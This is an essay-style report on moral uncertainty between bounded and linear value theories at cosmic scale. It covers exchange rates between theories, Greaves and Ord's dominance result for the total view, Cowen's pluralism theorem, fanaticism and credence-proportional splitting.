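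People might expand that far without any moral purpose. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to the essay, mentions people who would like 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. If many people wanted this, and making such copies were nearly as good a use of resources as any, filling the universe would produce a mostly-great future largely by accident. The linear theory would then be easygoing, even though it requires 5 × 10^21 solar systems' worth of value.

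Civilisations could still fall short of a mostly-great future by leaving too much of the universe untouched, perhaps as a nature reserve, or by travelling too slowly. If the best feasible future used nearly everything within reach at light speed, a civilisation limited to a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much, and couldn't have a mostly-great future however well it used that. So if only the scale step holds, a mostly-great future on the linear theory requires enormous size but not much else, and how rare such futures are depends on how often civilisations stay small.

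### Aiming at a narrow target

If the efficiency step also holds, the target is narrow, but people may still hit it. The definition of a narrow target assumes that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this with flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Wings are similarly rare among the possible products of a genome, yet natural selection has produced them more than once.

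One way to hit the target is for most people to adopt the right moral view and act on it. Forethought doubts this will happen. If there are objective moral truths, they may be so alien that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to converge. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

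Greater wealth might help, since people who have everything they want for themselves can spend the rest on others. But billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return. People's most insatiable desires also aren't necessarily moral, and some people may just want to own more galaxies.

The other way is to divide the resources. Suppose most people would be content with common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Because the majority needs so little, the total utilitarians would lose only about one part in 20 billion of what they could have had. Both groups would regard the result as nearly the best possible, and it would also be nearly the best possible on the credence-weighted mixture.

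Two groups with different linear theories have much less to offer each other. If each regards the other's favourite use of resources as worthless, a group with a tenth of the universe gets a tenth of the value it could have had, and at most one group can get more than half. A use that both groups valued highly would solve the problem. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create beings with plenty of both. But if the best use on each theory is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to be nearly as good on either theory. The efficiency step therefore makes the target both narrower and harder to reach by trade. Supporters of the right theory also might not start with a large share of resources. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the whole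 population. If one person in a thousand were altruistic, altruists would still be only about one in a hundred of those with approximately linear preferences, and they might not agree with each other.

MacAskill's estimates have changed with these arguments. He once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be, later raised that to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. These are averages, so they don't determine how likely a mostly-great future is. An average of 10% could mean a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future and otherwise nothing, or a guarantee that a tenth of all resources will go to the best use. The mixture gives these two prospects almost exactly the same value because it is nearly linear at that scale, but only the gamble includes any chance of a mostly-great future.

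## Two published arguments with the same structure

A linear term can come to dominate in the same way in population ethics, even without moral uncertainty. Greaves and Ord proved that, under the expected-value rule, anyone with some credence in the total view of population should rank certain options as that view does, provided the populations are large enough. Cowen's *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?* (1996) had found a similar pattern two decades earlier within a single theory that recognises several values.

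### Theories about population size

Every well-known theory of how population size matters has some implication that most people find hard to accept, and a series of impossibility theorems suggests that no cleverer theory will escape this. Greaves and Ord conclude that an honest inquirer has to be uncertain. They consider a person whose credence covers four kinds of theory:

- **Total view:** the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.
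- **Average view:** the value of an outcome is the average wellbeing of everyone in it, whatever their number.
- **Variable-value views:** extra people add value, but each adds less than the one before, and the sum approaches a ceiling.
- **Person-affecting views:** only some people count, either those who already exist or those who will exist whatever one chooses.

If wellbeing per person stays fixed while the number of people grows, the total view is a linear theory and the other three behave like bounded ones. (Without that condition, the average view can be linear in resources too.)

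### Three scenarios

Each scenario compares two options. A theory's stake is the difference in value between them on that theory.

The simplest scenario adds one person with a wellbeing of 5 to a population of n people whose average wellbeing is 10. On the total view this is an improvement of 5, however large n is. On the average view it is a loss of only 5/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The stakes on variable-value views also shrink towards zero, and on person-affecting views the newcomer doesn't count. In a large enough population, almost nothing offsets the total view's 5. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and treats a unit of average wellbeing as equal to a unit of total wellbeing. For them, adding the newcomer becomes the better option when n exceeds 98.

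When credence is divided between the total and average views, the total view decides the ranking if the population is large. Variable-value views do the opposite, resembling the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Philosophers designed them to fit the common intuition that adding a person of below-average wellbeing improves a small population but makes a large one worse.

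In the extinction scenario, an action would make the present generation slightly better off but create some chance that no later generation exists. As the number of possible future people goes to infinity, the case for safety on the total view grows in proportion to that number. The case for the risky action on a person-affecting view is the present generation's gain, which stays constant.

In the space settlement scenario, people on Earth give up some wellbeing to start civilisations on other planets, and the number of settlements goes to infinity. If the settlers' lives are worth living, the total view's stake grows with each new settlement. The average view may favour or oppose settlement, depending on how well off the settlers are, but its stake has a fixed limit. The person-affecting objection is limited to what people on Earth give up.

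In all three scenarios, once the total view's preferred option is ahead, adding more people never reverses the ranking. In the extinction and settlement scenarios, its lead also grows without limit, so even a small chance of affecting a vast population can determine a decision.

Greaves and Ord don't claim that every conceivable theory would lose. A "reverse total view", on which the value of an outcome is minus its total wellbeing, would have just as much at stake. But a theory that resists the total view in the extinction case must favour the risky action more and more strongly, without limit, as the threatened population grows. The only partial exception they know of is the family of critical-level views, which count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. (Strictly, the theory that prevails is a member of this family, with a threshold averaged over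 the person's credences.)

Their result holds for any exchange rate that doesn't vary with population size. If the person in the first scenario treated a unit of average wellbeing as worth a million units of total wellbeing, the switch would come at about 99 million people instead of 98. Suppose instead that a unit of average wellbeing is worth n units of total wellbeing, where n is the population size. This rate is reasonable because raising everyone's wellbeing by one unit then has the same value on both theories. The average view's loss from adding the newcomer becomes 5n/(n + 1), which approaches 5 instead of zero as n grows. At 99% credence, the average view determines the verdict at every population size.

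### How large the stakes are

A limit result doesn't show that real populations are large enough. To check this, Greaves and Ord worked out the stakes for a person with credence only in the total view and a person-affecting view. They used a scale on which both theories give the same value to any change in an existing person's wellbeing. Their assumptions for the extinction case are as follows:

- humanity would otherwise last another million years on average;
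- seven billion people would live in each century, for a hundred years each;
- the present generation can reduce the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000;
- doing so costs each person 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing.

There would be 70 trillion future people, so on the total view the reduction in risk is worth 700 million lives. Subtracting the loss equivalent to seven million lives leaves a net gain of 693 million, 99 times the amount at stake on the person-affecting view. Reducing the risk is therefore the better option if the person's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view.

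This figure depends heavily on how much the sacrifice reduces the risk. If the reduction were only one in a million, the total view's stake would be nine times its rival's, and the relative credence would have to be about 11%. If it were one in ten million, the sacrifice would not be worthwhile even on the total view, since the benefit would only just make up for the loss.

For settlement, they assume humanity could settle one in a million of the planets in our galaxy, or about 100,000. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. People on Earth would give up 10% of their quality of life for a century to start the process. Each settlement is then worth a hundred centuries of life on Earth, and all of them together are worth ten million. The sacrifice is equivalent to a tenth of one century, so the ratio is 100 million to one,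 and a relative credence of about one in 100 million is enough.

Greaves and Ord add that the total view would still prevail, at any remotely reasonable credences, even with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each. That seems too strong, because the same arithmetic gives a ratio of about 50, so someone with a relative credence of 1% in the total view would oppose settlement. But their main estimate uses only a very small part of one of the billions of galaxies within reach.

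They also considered scales designed to give each theory equal influence. The total view can still prevail on some of these scales, but under more complicated conditions.

### People we can't affect

More may be at stake on the average view than these scenarios suggest. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, point out that an average over everyone includes the dead, wild animals and any inhabitants of other planets. Our choices don't affect most of this population. If this unaffected background population is much larger than the population our choices do affect, the average view ranks options almost exactly as a critical-level view does, with the background population's average wellbeing as the threshold. Each additional person then matters about as much as the one before.

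The background population could well be that large. By a conservative estimate, at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Tarsney and Thomas calculated what different background populations would imply for a choice between present wellbeing and the risk of an existential catastrophe. They assumed ten billion present people with wellbeing 1, 10^17 future people with wellbeing 2, a background average of zero, and a 50% risk to begin with. On their figures, these are the reductions in risk that would justify giving up 1% of present wellbeing on the average view:

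| Background population | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 200 |
| 10^13 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 10^20 | 1 in 2 billion |

The last figure is practically the same as on the corresponding critical-level view. In this example the average view supports the same choice as the total view, but it would oppose it if the background population were better off than future people. Each future person would then lower the average, and the average view's stake would at first grow in proportion to the number of future people. It would level off only when the future population became comparable in size to the background population. The stake grows as x/(1 + x), where x is the ratio of the future population to the background population.

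The limit result, in which the future population eventually outgrows any fixed background, still holds. But Tarsney and Thomas suggest, with much less confidence than they have in their figure for mammals, that the background population may be larger than any population we could create. The universe as a whole appears to be at least a hundred times as large as the part we can reach, and other civilisations may live in the rest of it. With a background population that large, the average view would be nearly linear over every population size we could create. The result would then depend on the credences and the exchange rate, because size alone wouldn't make the total view prevail.

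### Insurance or a mugging?

Some people will take the dominance of the total view as a reason to reject the expected-value rule. The total view implies what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population, however large and happy, there is a better one in which everyone's life is barely worth living. Under the expected-value rule, even people who think the total view is probably false may have to accept that, for any large and happy population, they should rank some population of barely worthwhile lives higher. Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion.

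For example, one population might have ten billion people at wellbeing 100, and a much larger one might have everyone at wellbeing 1. On the total view, the larger population is better if it has more than a trillion people. Someone might instead have 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, and count one unit of average wellbeing as ten billion units of total wellbeing, so that a change in the first population's wellbeing has the same value on both views. This person should also rank the larger population higher if it has more than about 99 trillion people.

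If the person gives some credence to critical-level views, the rule strictly implies only a weaker version, in which the lives are just above the threshold that the person's credences produce. Greaves and Ord accept that this helps little if the threshold is close to zero. They also argue that the effective version is somewhat easier to believe than the original, because most rival theories rank the happy population higher by only a modest amount, while the total view ranks the other population higher by an amount that grows without limit. This gives the person a reason to defer to the total view even if it is probably false.

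Another objection is that following the rule resembles paying Pascal's mugger. In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger claims to have secret powers and offers you any finite amount of utility in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is any chance the stranger is telling the truth, some promised amount is large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. That seems absurd, and it seems just as absurd that someone who is more than 99.9999% sure that setting cats on fire for fun is very bad should do it because of a tiny credence that it is extremely good.

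Greaves and Ord reply that a low probability isn't enough to make a decision absurd. People sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. Given the state of the debate, they think a person's credence in the total view and other critical-level views should probably be at least 1%, which makes the case much more like insurance than like Pascal's mugging. They also argue that the recommendations aren't repugnant in themselves, since most people already believe that human extinction would be very bad and that space settlement would be neutral at worst.

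They concede, however, that the Effective Repugnant Conclusion, even in its weaker version, follows from any credence above zero, so it is much more like the mugging and counts more plausibly against the rule. They think this supports only a conservative modification, limited to extreme cases. They also say that rejecting the rule because of the extinction and settlement results themselves isn't unreasonable, and that they haven't argued against doing so. But anyone who wants to avoid those results will probably have to reject the rule, because a reasonable person's credence in the total view is unlikely to be low enough to avoid them otherwise.

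The comparison with insurance is convincing for a 1% credence and a stake 99 times as large. It is less convincing for the mixture of bounded and linear value at cosmic scale, because the linear term dominates even at credences far below one in a million, where the comparison no longer applies. Even at 1%, the mixture leads to accepting gambles on ordinary facts at odds like those in Pascal's mugging. For example, a 1 in 10^20 chance of the best use of the reachable universe, with extinction otherwise, comes out better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A person might accept the 1% credence as a kind of insurance and still balk at that gamble.

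It is also hard to find a modification that excludes only the extreme cases. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examined several ways to stop improbable, high-stakes theories from dominating the expected-value rule. Insisting that value is bounded doesn't help a person who has any credence in an unbounded theory. A more promising idea is to keep the theories as they are and put a ceiling on the numbers that go into the average. Suppose the options have these values:

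| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 99.999% | 10 | 5 |
| High-stakes | 0.001% | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The ordinary average is about 10 for A and 15 for B, so the high-stakes theory determines the ranking. If we first apply a function with a ceiling of 100 to each value, the averages are about 10 and 5, so A is better.

But the ceiling also removes differences that should count. Suppose a theory with 49% credence puts A ahead by 100,000, and a theory with 51% credence puts B ahead by 10,000. Intuitively A is the better choice, since the credences are nearly equal and A's lead is ten times as large. With the ceiling, both leads shrink to about 100, so B comes out better because its theory has slightly more credence.

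Baker also notes that a person may be unsure whether a ceiling is appropriate at all. As the stakes rise, the case for B grows without limit under the uncapped rule but barely changes under the capped one. If the person averaged the two rules by credence, the uncapped rule would dominate, just as the linear theory did. There is no agreed way to settle such doubts. One could hold that the correct decision rule applies to everyone, whatever they believe about decision rules, but would then have to explain why doubts about morality should count and doubts about decision theory shouldn't.

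### Several values in one theory

It might seem that a person could avoid all this by being certain of one theory, provided that the theory gives weight to more than total wellbeing. Cowen showed that this isn't enough. The setting is a theory that compares whole societies by their total utility (here, total wellbeing) and by other values such as culture and dignity. No such theory can satisfy all four of these axioms:

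1. **Universal domain:** the theory ranks all outcomes.
2. **The value of total utility:** an outcome with more total utility is better in at least that respect.
3. **Value pluralism:** no single value can outweigh all the others through sheer quantity. A society that lacks everything else shouldn't come out ahead on one strength alone.
4. **Nonvanishing value:** a very large addition to any value always makes a significant difference, however much of it there already is.

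The third and fourth axioms conflict. Suppose we keep adding utility to a society with very little culture or dignity and change nothing else. The third axiom requires that its overall value never exceed some fixed level, since otherwise enough utility would eventually put it ahead of a society rich in both. The fourth requires each large addition of utility to raise its overall value by a significant amount. But a quantity that keeps rising without passing a fixed level must converge, so the increases must eventually become arbitrarily small.

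For example, suppose the richer society leads by 1,000 points, and each additional billion happy people adds at least a thousandth of a point to the other society's score. After a million such additions, or 10^15 people, the lead is gone. A larger lead or a smaller minimum contribution only raises the number of people required.

This proof doesn't refer to credence, so it also shows that the linear term dominates in a theory on which overall value is the sum of several bounded values and one linear value. The only difference is that w, the slope of the linear term, is now the theory's own weight for total utility instead of a credence multiplied by an exchange rate, so there is no need to compare units across theories. If the theory ranks gambles between utility and dignity, those rankings fix how much one is worth in terms of the other.

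Cowen considers which axiom to drop. Dropping the first would mean giving up on the puzzle, which arose only because people thought they could compare the two societies. Dropping the second would mean giving utility no weight at all, as some rights-based theories do. Dropping the third would mean accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng was willing to do. The fourth is the weakest, and dropping it allows for capped utility, which this report calls a bounded theory. Under capped utility, additional utility can add only a limited amount to the value of a society.

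Capped utility has problems of its own. If the value of extra people depends on how many there already are, then discovering a large population on another planet, or a serious error in the census, could make many human lives worth much less than we had thought. The cap also does not solve similar problems that involve only existing people. In one of Cowen's cases, a resource windfall could make twenty million people fantastically happy or make everybody's chair very slightly more comfortable. With enough people, the chairs produce more total utility. In another, a very long life that is barely worth living at any moment contains more utility than two hundred years of ecstatic happiness.

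Giving up the fourth axiom isn't enough to protect the other values either. The contribution of total utility to overall value must also have an upper limit. If overall value rose with the logarithm of total utility, each further billion people would add less than the one before, and the amount added would shrink towards zero. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so enough people would still outweigh any amount of culture and dignity.

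Someone who is certain of a pluralist theory can impose such a ceiling. Someone with divided credence can't do so as easily, even if they find capped utility by far the most plausible view. If they are 99% confident in it and 1% confident in a theory with uncapped utility, the mixture again has a constant slope at large scales. The problem can arise without moral uncertainty, but under the expected-value rule, moral uncertainty takes away the most natural solution.

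When Cowen raised these problems in an interview, MacAskill appealed to moral uncertainty. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that theories of moral uncertainty are themselves systematic ways of ranking options, so one value can swamp the rest under them too. This is true of the expected-value rule but not of every theory of moral uncertainty, since under Nash bargaining the linear theory's influence need not grow with the size of the universe.

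The essay suggests giving up universal domain. On this view, as utility accumulates on one side of a comparison, the two outcomes eventually become impossible to rank systematically, and people have to rely on judgement in context. The essay reports more than 60% confidence in something like this position. It would prevent one value from dominating without implying that large numbers stop mattering. But such a theory might not rank common-sense utopia against a small chance of filling the universe, which would leave people to make that choice without its help.

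Cowen later proposed a different restriction in *Resolving The Repugnant Conclusion* (2001). He argues that the Repugnant Conclusion has much in common with arguments that rely on infinite value, such as Pascal's Wager. Whoever poses the problem first specifies how little each life is worth and then picks a population large enough to compensate, so a finite number can "act like infinity". Cowen's remedy is to fix the largest population under consideration in advance. Within that limit every additional happy life can still count in full, unlike under capped utility, which he calls unconvincing.

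This may help with Pascal's mugger, who chooses the reward after hearing how sceptical the victim is. It helps much less with the mixture of bounded and linear value, because the figure of 10^22 solar systems comes from astronomy and doesn't depend on anyone's credences. At 1% credence in the linear theory, that figure is already about 10^20 times the total crossover.

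## How the two theories are put on one scale

So far the exchange rate k has been 1, so the first happy lives count the same on both theories. Other exchange rates are defensible, and some of them stop the linear theory from dominating. The easiest way to compare exchange rates is by the size of the future that both theories value equally.

### Agreement at size A

Suppose the theories agree about the value of a future of A solar systems, where A is well past the levelling-off point. That future is worth very nearly 1 on the bounded theory and A on the linear theory, so k has to be 1/A. If a civilisation uses everything within reach, the linear term is then pR/A and the bounded term is 1 − p. The linear term is therefore larger only if

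p/(1 − p) > A/R

| Size on which the theories agree | A/R | Credence above which the linear term is larger at R | Linear term at R when p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 10^−22 | 10^−22 | 10^20 |
| One galaxy of 10^11 stars | 10^−11 | One in 100 billion | 10^9 |
| Everything reachable | 1 | One half | 0.01 |

(The example function gives one solar system a value of 0.63, not 1, so the exact threshold in the first row is 1.6 × 10^−22.)

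For small credences, then, the linear theory stops dominating roughly when A/R rises above p. At 1% credence, the linear term is still larger at R as long as the future on which the theories agree is smaller than about a billion galaxies. At one in a million, that limit falls to about a hundred thousand galaxies.

If the two theories assign the same value to the best use of everything reachable, k is 1/R and the linear term never exceeds p. At p = 1%, a civilisation with ten solar systems should then accept at most a 1% risk of extinction for the chance to fill the universe, whereas with k = 1 it should accept almost any risk. With k at 1/R, a common-sense utopia also counts as mostly great. Even someone with 60% credence in the linear theory would count a future as mostly great if it used a sixth of the reachable universe well.

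The linear theory still has some influence under this scaling. The marginal crossover for the example function is now ln((1 − p)A/p). At p = 1%, that is about 55 solar systems, up from 4.6. When every possible outcome is well above that size, the mixture ranks gambles as the linear theory does, because the outcomes have almost the same value under the bounded theory. But the scaling does prevent the linear theory from outweighing the badness of extinction under the bounded theory.

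### Shared content or equal say

The case for a small A, like the case for k = 1, is that the theories already agree about small futures. They disagree about large ones. On the linear theory, filling the reachable universe is twice as good as filling half of it, while on the bounded theory the two are practically equal.

Oddly, if k is 1/R, so that the theories agree at R, saving a life today also matters about 10^22 times less if the linear theory is true than if the bounded theory is. Someone who came to accept the linear theory would have to conclude that saving a life had been almost worthless by their old standard, even though they have changed their mind only about whether later lives count for as much as the first ones.

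*Beyond Existential Risk* lists five ways of fixing the scale. One is to choose two outcomes and set the difference in value between them equal across all theories. The paper's example is the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe, which matches the theories at a very small A. Three others use the best and worst outcomes that physics and our resources allow, and equalize the distance from best to worst, from best to zero, or from worst to zero. The fifth equalizes the variance of value across outcomes. According to the paper, none of the five makes the best outcome on a reasonable bounded theory better than the best outcome on an unbounded one, which in the formula means that none puts A above R.

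The last four are appealing because they seem fair. If every theory has the same range or the same variance, two theories with equal credence have, in some sense, equal influence. Baker objects that equal influence ignores that more is at stake in some theories than in others. Suppose someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to the global poor and in Dudeism, a mock religion that advises people to take it easy. Intuitively, this person should spend much more on charity than on bowling, because failing to help matters far more if Singer is right than failing to relax does if Dudeism is right.

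Variance scaling also needs a set of outcomes with weights on them, and the choice of weights affects k. For example, suppose that the outcomes are extinction with weight e, common-sense utopia, and a civilisation that fills the reachable universe with weight q. If common-sense utopia is practically at the bounded theory's ceiling, the bounded theory's variance is e(1 − e) and the linear theory's is q(1 − q)R². Making them equal gives

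kR = √[e(1 − e) / (q(1 − q))]

If e is one half and q is 1%, kR is about 5, and the linear term is larger at R for any credence p above about one in six. If p is 1%, the linear term is larger only when q is below about 1 in 39,000. So the linear theory gets more weight when universe-filling futures are rarer. Nearly all of its variance comes from those futures, so k has to be larger when they are rarer to keep the variance the same.

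### Three theories at equal credence

Forethought works through a case with three utilitarian theories, each with one-third credence. One is unbounded in both directions, one is bounded in both, and one is bounded above but not below. On the last of these, the worst feasible future is far worse than the best is good. If extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1 on every theory, the essay's illustrative values are these:

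| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Averaging across the theories gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.533, just enough to make it mostly great. This is consistent with the result at A = R, where the linear theory would need more than half the credence to prevail, because here it has only a third.

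The essay then uses the same theories to compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best feasible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future.

- **Agreement about the best feasible future.** The safety-focused option scores 0.53 and the upside-focused option −333, far worse than extinction.
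- **Variance.** Forethought finds the options about equally good, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. But giving the four futures in the table equal weight puts the upside-focused option ahead, at 0.46 against 0.35.
- **Shared content.** The upside-focused option scores about 1,670 and the safety-focused one about 170.

(Each scaling has its own units, so only the comparison within each one is meaningful.)

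The shared-content scaling first matches the unbounded theory to the one bounded only above. Both rank every trade-off between bad things the same way, so they should give the worst feasible future the same value. Matching them there multiplies the unbounded theory's values by 10,000. The scaling then matches the two bounded theories, which rank all good futures the same way and so should share a scale for them. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the other two, so the three nearly agree at the scale of one solar system. Averaged across the three theories, the value of common-sense utopia falls from 0.533 of the best feasible future's to about 0.0003.

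The enormous negative score under the first scaling comes entirely from the 10% chance of the worst feasible future. If that 10% were added to the chance of extinction, the upside-focused option would be better under all three scalings. A simpler choice, between common-sense utopia for certain and an even chance of the best feasible future or extinction, shows how the scale affects the ceiling alone. The certain utopia is slightly better, at 0.533 against 0.5, if the theories agree about the best feasible future. The gamble is better under the shared-content scaling, and also under variance scaling if the four futures have equal weight.

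Forethought tentatively concludes that the best feasible future is further above extinction on the unbounded theory than on either bounded one, under the two approaches it finds most plausible, variance and shared content. So if every outcome is at least as good as extinction, the unbounded theory should probably account for most of the difference between options.

### If the universe turns out to be larger

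Forethought rejects scales based on the best or worst feasible future because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. The essay calls it absurd that this news would have forced anyone using such a scale to cut the linear theory's weight more than a billionfold, even for choices between options whose size they already knew.

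For example, suppose someone has 90% credence in the linear theory and believes that only one galaxy of 10^11 stars is within reach. They can choose common-sense utopia for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of 10^10 flourishing solar systems and extinction. If the two theories are set to agree at R, the gamble is better, at 0.095 to 0.063 for common-sense utopia. They then learn that R is 10^22. The linear term almost vanishes from both options, the gamble drops to 0.05, and common-sense utopia becomes better. The person now chooses the option that is better on the bounded theory, even though they still think the linear theory is 90% likely and neither option involves any of the newly discovered galaxies.

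Greaves and Ord's result requires that the exchange rate not vary with size. Agreement at R violates this condition, and variance scaling can too. In the three-outcome example, kR depends only on the weights, so if R grows a billionfold and the weights stay the same, k shrinks a billionfold. Forethought treats variance scaling as more plausible than the scales it rejects, but the same objection applies to variance scaling unless the variance covers outcomes that don't depend on our universe's actual size.

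In a footnote, the essay raises a counter-argument that would go even further against the linear theory. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, a supporter of the linear theory would have most wanted influence in the largest possible worlds. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai restates a similar argument from a 2014 post. According to this argument, a total utilitarian should have been willing to trade influence in this universe for influence in universes with far more resources, and so perhaps should behave as if they had made that trade.

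Suppose that a universe of 10^22 solar systems and one of 10^40 seem equally likely, and that advocates of the linear theory will decide 1% of the important choices in either. They could give advocates of the bounded theory their 1% in the smaller universe in exchange for an extra 0.9% in the larger one. For the linear side, the larger universe matters 10^18 times as much, so the trade nearly doubles their expected value. For the bounded side, choices about extinction matter about equally in both universes, so they come out slightly ahead. Both sides should therefore accept. If the universe then turns out to be the smaller one, advocates of the linear theory will decide none of the important choices.

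This sets the scale so that the two theories agree about the best use of the largest universe that once seemed possible. If A is 10^40 and R is 10^22, the linear theory prevails only if p/(1 − p) exceeds 10^18, so the bounded theory prevails unless the person is almost perfectly certain of the linear one. This version also avoids the objection about the 1920s, because A no longer depends on which universe we turn out to live in. The discovery therefore leaves k unchanged and raises the linear theory's stake in proportion to the new resources.

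But nobody made the deal, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* accepts that a total utilitarian may have reasons to reject the argument. The argument also assumes that each theory has a fixed share of influence to trade. Under the expected-value rule with k = 1, the linear theory already outweighs the bounded one in the smaller universe, and it would gain nothing in the larger universe by giving up the smaller one. The argument also has no natural stopping point, and it can lead to a result at least as extreme as the linear dominance it was meant to prevent. If infinite resources ever seemed possible, A would be infinite, and the linear theory would have no weight in any finite universe at any credence short of certainty.

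### Credence that falls as the stakes rise

The result would also fail if the credence p were below about 10^−22 (with k = 1). A general rule could justify such a low credence if it required credence in a theory to fall at least as fast as the value at stake under that theory rises. But this rule brings back the problem of the larger universe. In the 1920s, it would have required people to become a billion times less confident that later happy lives count for as much as earlier ones, because astronomers had found that the universe was larger than previously thought.

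Greaves and Ord agree that very low credence is reasonable for what they call "hysterical" theories, such as a version of a familiar theory on which everything matters a million times more than on the natural version. The linear theory with k = 1 gives a single life about the same value as the bounded theory does, and its huge totals come from the number of lives, so it isn't hysterical in this sense.

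Even inflated theories may be hard to dismiss. Baker points out that multiplying all of a theory's values by a constant doesn't change its verdicts or explanations, or make it more complicated. The only reason left to prefer the original is raw intuition about how much things matter, which can hardly justify extreme confidence. If credence in the inflated versions falls more slowly than the multiplier rises, the average is infinite, as it was for ever more extreme views about the best use of resources. But the same reasoning applies to inflated bounded theories, so it makes the mixture undefined without favouring either side.

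Two proposals from decision theory leave credences unchanged but limit their effect. One is philosopher Lara Buchak's form of risk aversion, which can, for example, replace the probability of the better outcome with its square. A 1% credence then counts as 0.01%, but with k = 1 the linear theory still contributes 10^18 at R. The threshold credence rises from 10^−22 to 10^−11, which is still far lower than almost anyone's credence. The other proposal rounds small enough probabilities down to zero, which would give a definite cut-off. But it would treat a gamble that almost certainly pays a penny and has a tiny chance of doom as a free penny, and no sensible cut-off would exclude a theory with 1% credence.

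The other proposal is to ignore whatever one knows to be false, even if one's credence in it isn't quite zero. This works well against Pascal's mugger, since most people would say they know the stranger has no secret powers. It applies here only if a person knows that the linear theory is false. Baker argues that nobody knows this about total utilitarianism, which seems right given how many people have studied total utilitarianism and still accept it.

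### No common scale, or an uncertain one

A more radical response is that value on one theory cannot be compared with value on another, so the mixture is meaningless. Greaves and Ord illustrate the worry with a choice between four people at wellbeing 50 and sixteen people at wellbeing 25. The average view favours the smaller population by 25, and the total view favours the larger by 200. With equal credence in the two views, the larger population seems better, but multiplying every value on the average view by a million reverses the result.

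Someone who accepts this conclusion can still rank two options when both theories rank them the same way. For instance, they can say that a flourishing civilisation across the galaxy is better than common-sense utopia. But they can't rank common-sense utopia against a gamble on filling the universe, because the theories disagree. With 1% credence in the linear theory, they can say that common-sense utopia is 99% likely to be mostly great, but they can't work out from this how much of it to risk for something larger.

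MacAskill and colleagues treat the expected-value rule as a default and depart from it when the expectation isn't well defined. For theories that assign numerical values but share no unit, they propose variance scaling, as Baker notes. So someone who denies that there is a common scale may still end up choosing one on grounds of fairness, with the problems described above.

A person might instead think that a common scale exists but be unsure what it is. On what Greaves and Ord call the universal-scale approach, the linear theory has many versions, which rank all gambles the same way but differ in how much everything matters. The result of averaging over these versions depends on which theory's unit stays fixed. Suppose p is 1%, and the person has 1% credence that the theories agree about one solar system and 99% credence that they agree about everything reachable.

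- If the bounded theory's ceiling is always 1, the exchange rate is either 1 or 10^−22, and its average is about 0.01. The linear term at R is about 10^18, and the bounded term is 0.99.
- If a solar system is always worth 1 on the linear theory, the bounded theory's ceiling is either 1 or 10^22, and its average is about 10^22. The bounded term is now about a hundred times the linear term at R.

The beliefs about the exchange rate are the same in both cases, but the verdicts are opposite. To avoid this, the person needs opinions about how much is at stake under each theory, measured on a scale independent of both. It is hard to see what evidence could support those opinions. Greaves and Ord mention that rationality might require each person to settle on some scale but permit many different ones. If so, two people with the same credences and the same beliefs about astronomy could reasonably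 disagree about whether the linear theory dominates.

### Splitting resources by credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant start from a different intuition in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*. They imagine Jane, who wants to give away her fortune but is torn between a theory on which she should fund deworming pills for distant children and one on which she should support local soup kitchens. It seems natural for her to split the money in proportion to her credences, which is roughly how some large philanthropists already handle such doubts. This method requires no exchange rate between the theories. Applied to the future, it would give the linear theory 1% of the resources at 1% credence, however large the universe was.

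The drawback is that many choices don't involve divisible resources. A civilisation deciding whether to risk extinction can't put just 1% of itself at risk. Splitting also doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two example theories, since both favour putting every solar system to its best use and differ only about gambles.

Even where splitting is possible, it can be reckless. In one of the paper's cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mine shaft and twenty canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. On one theory it is better to save the giraffes, and on the other it is better to save the canaries. Dividing the effort between the shafts would save none of the animals, which is the worst outcome on both theories. In another case, Jane has equal credence in a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility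 charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Giving all of it to a malaria charity would be better on both theories.

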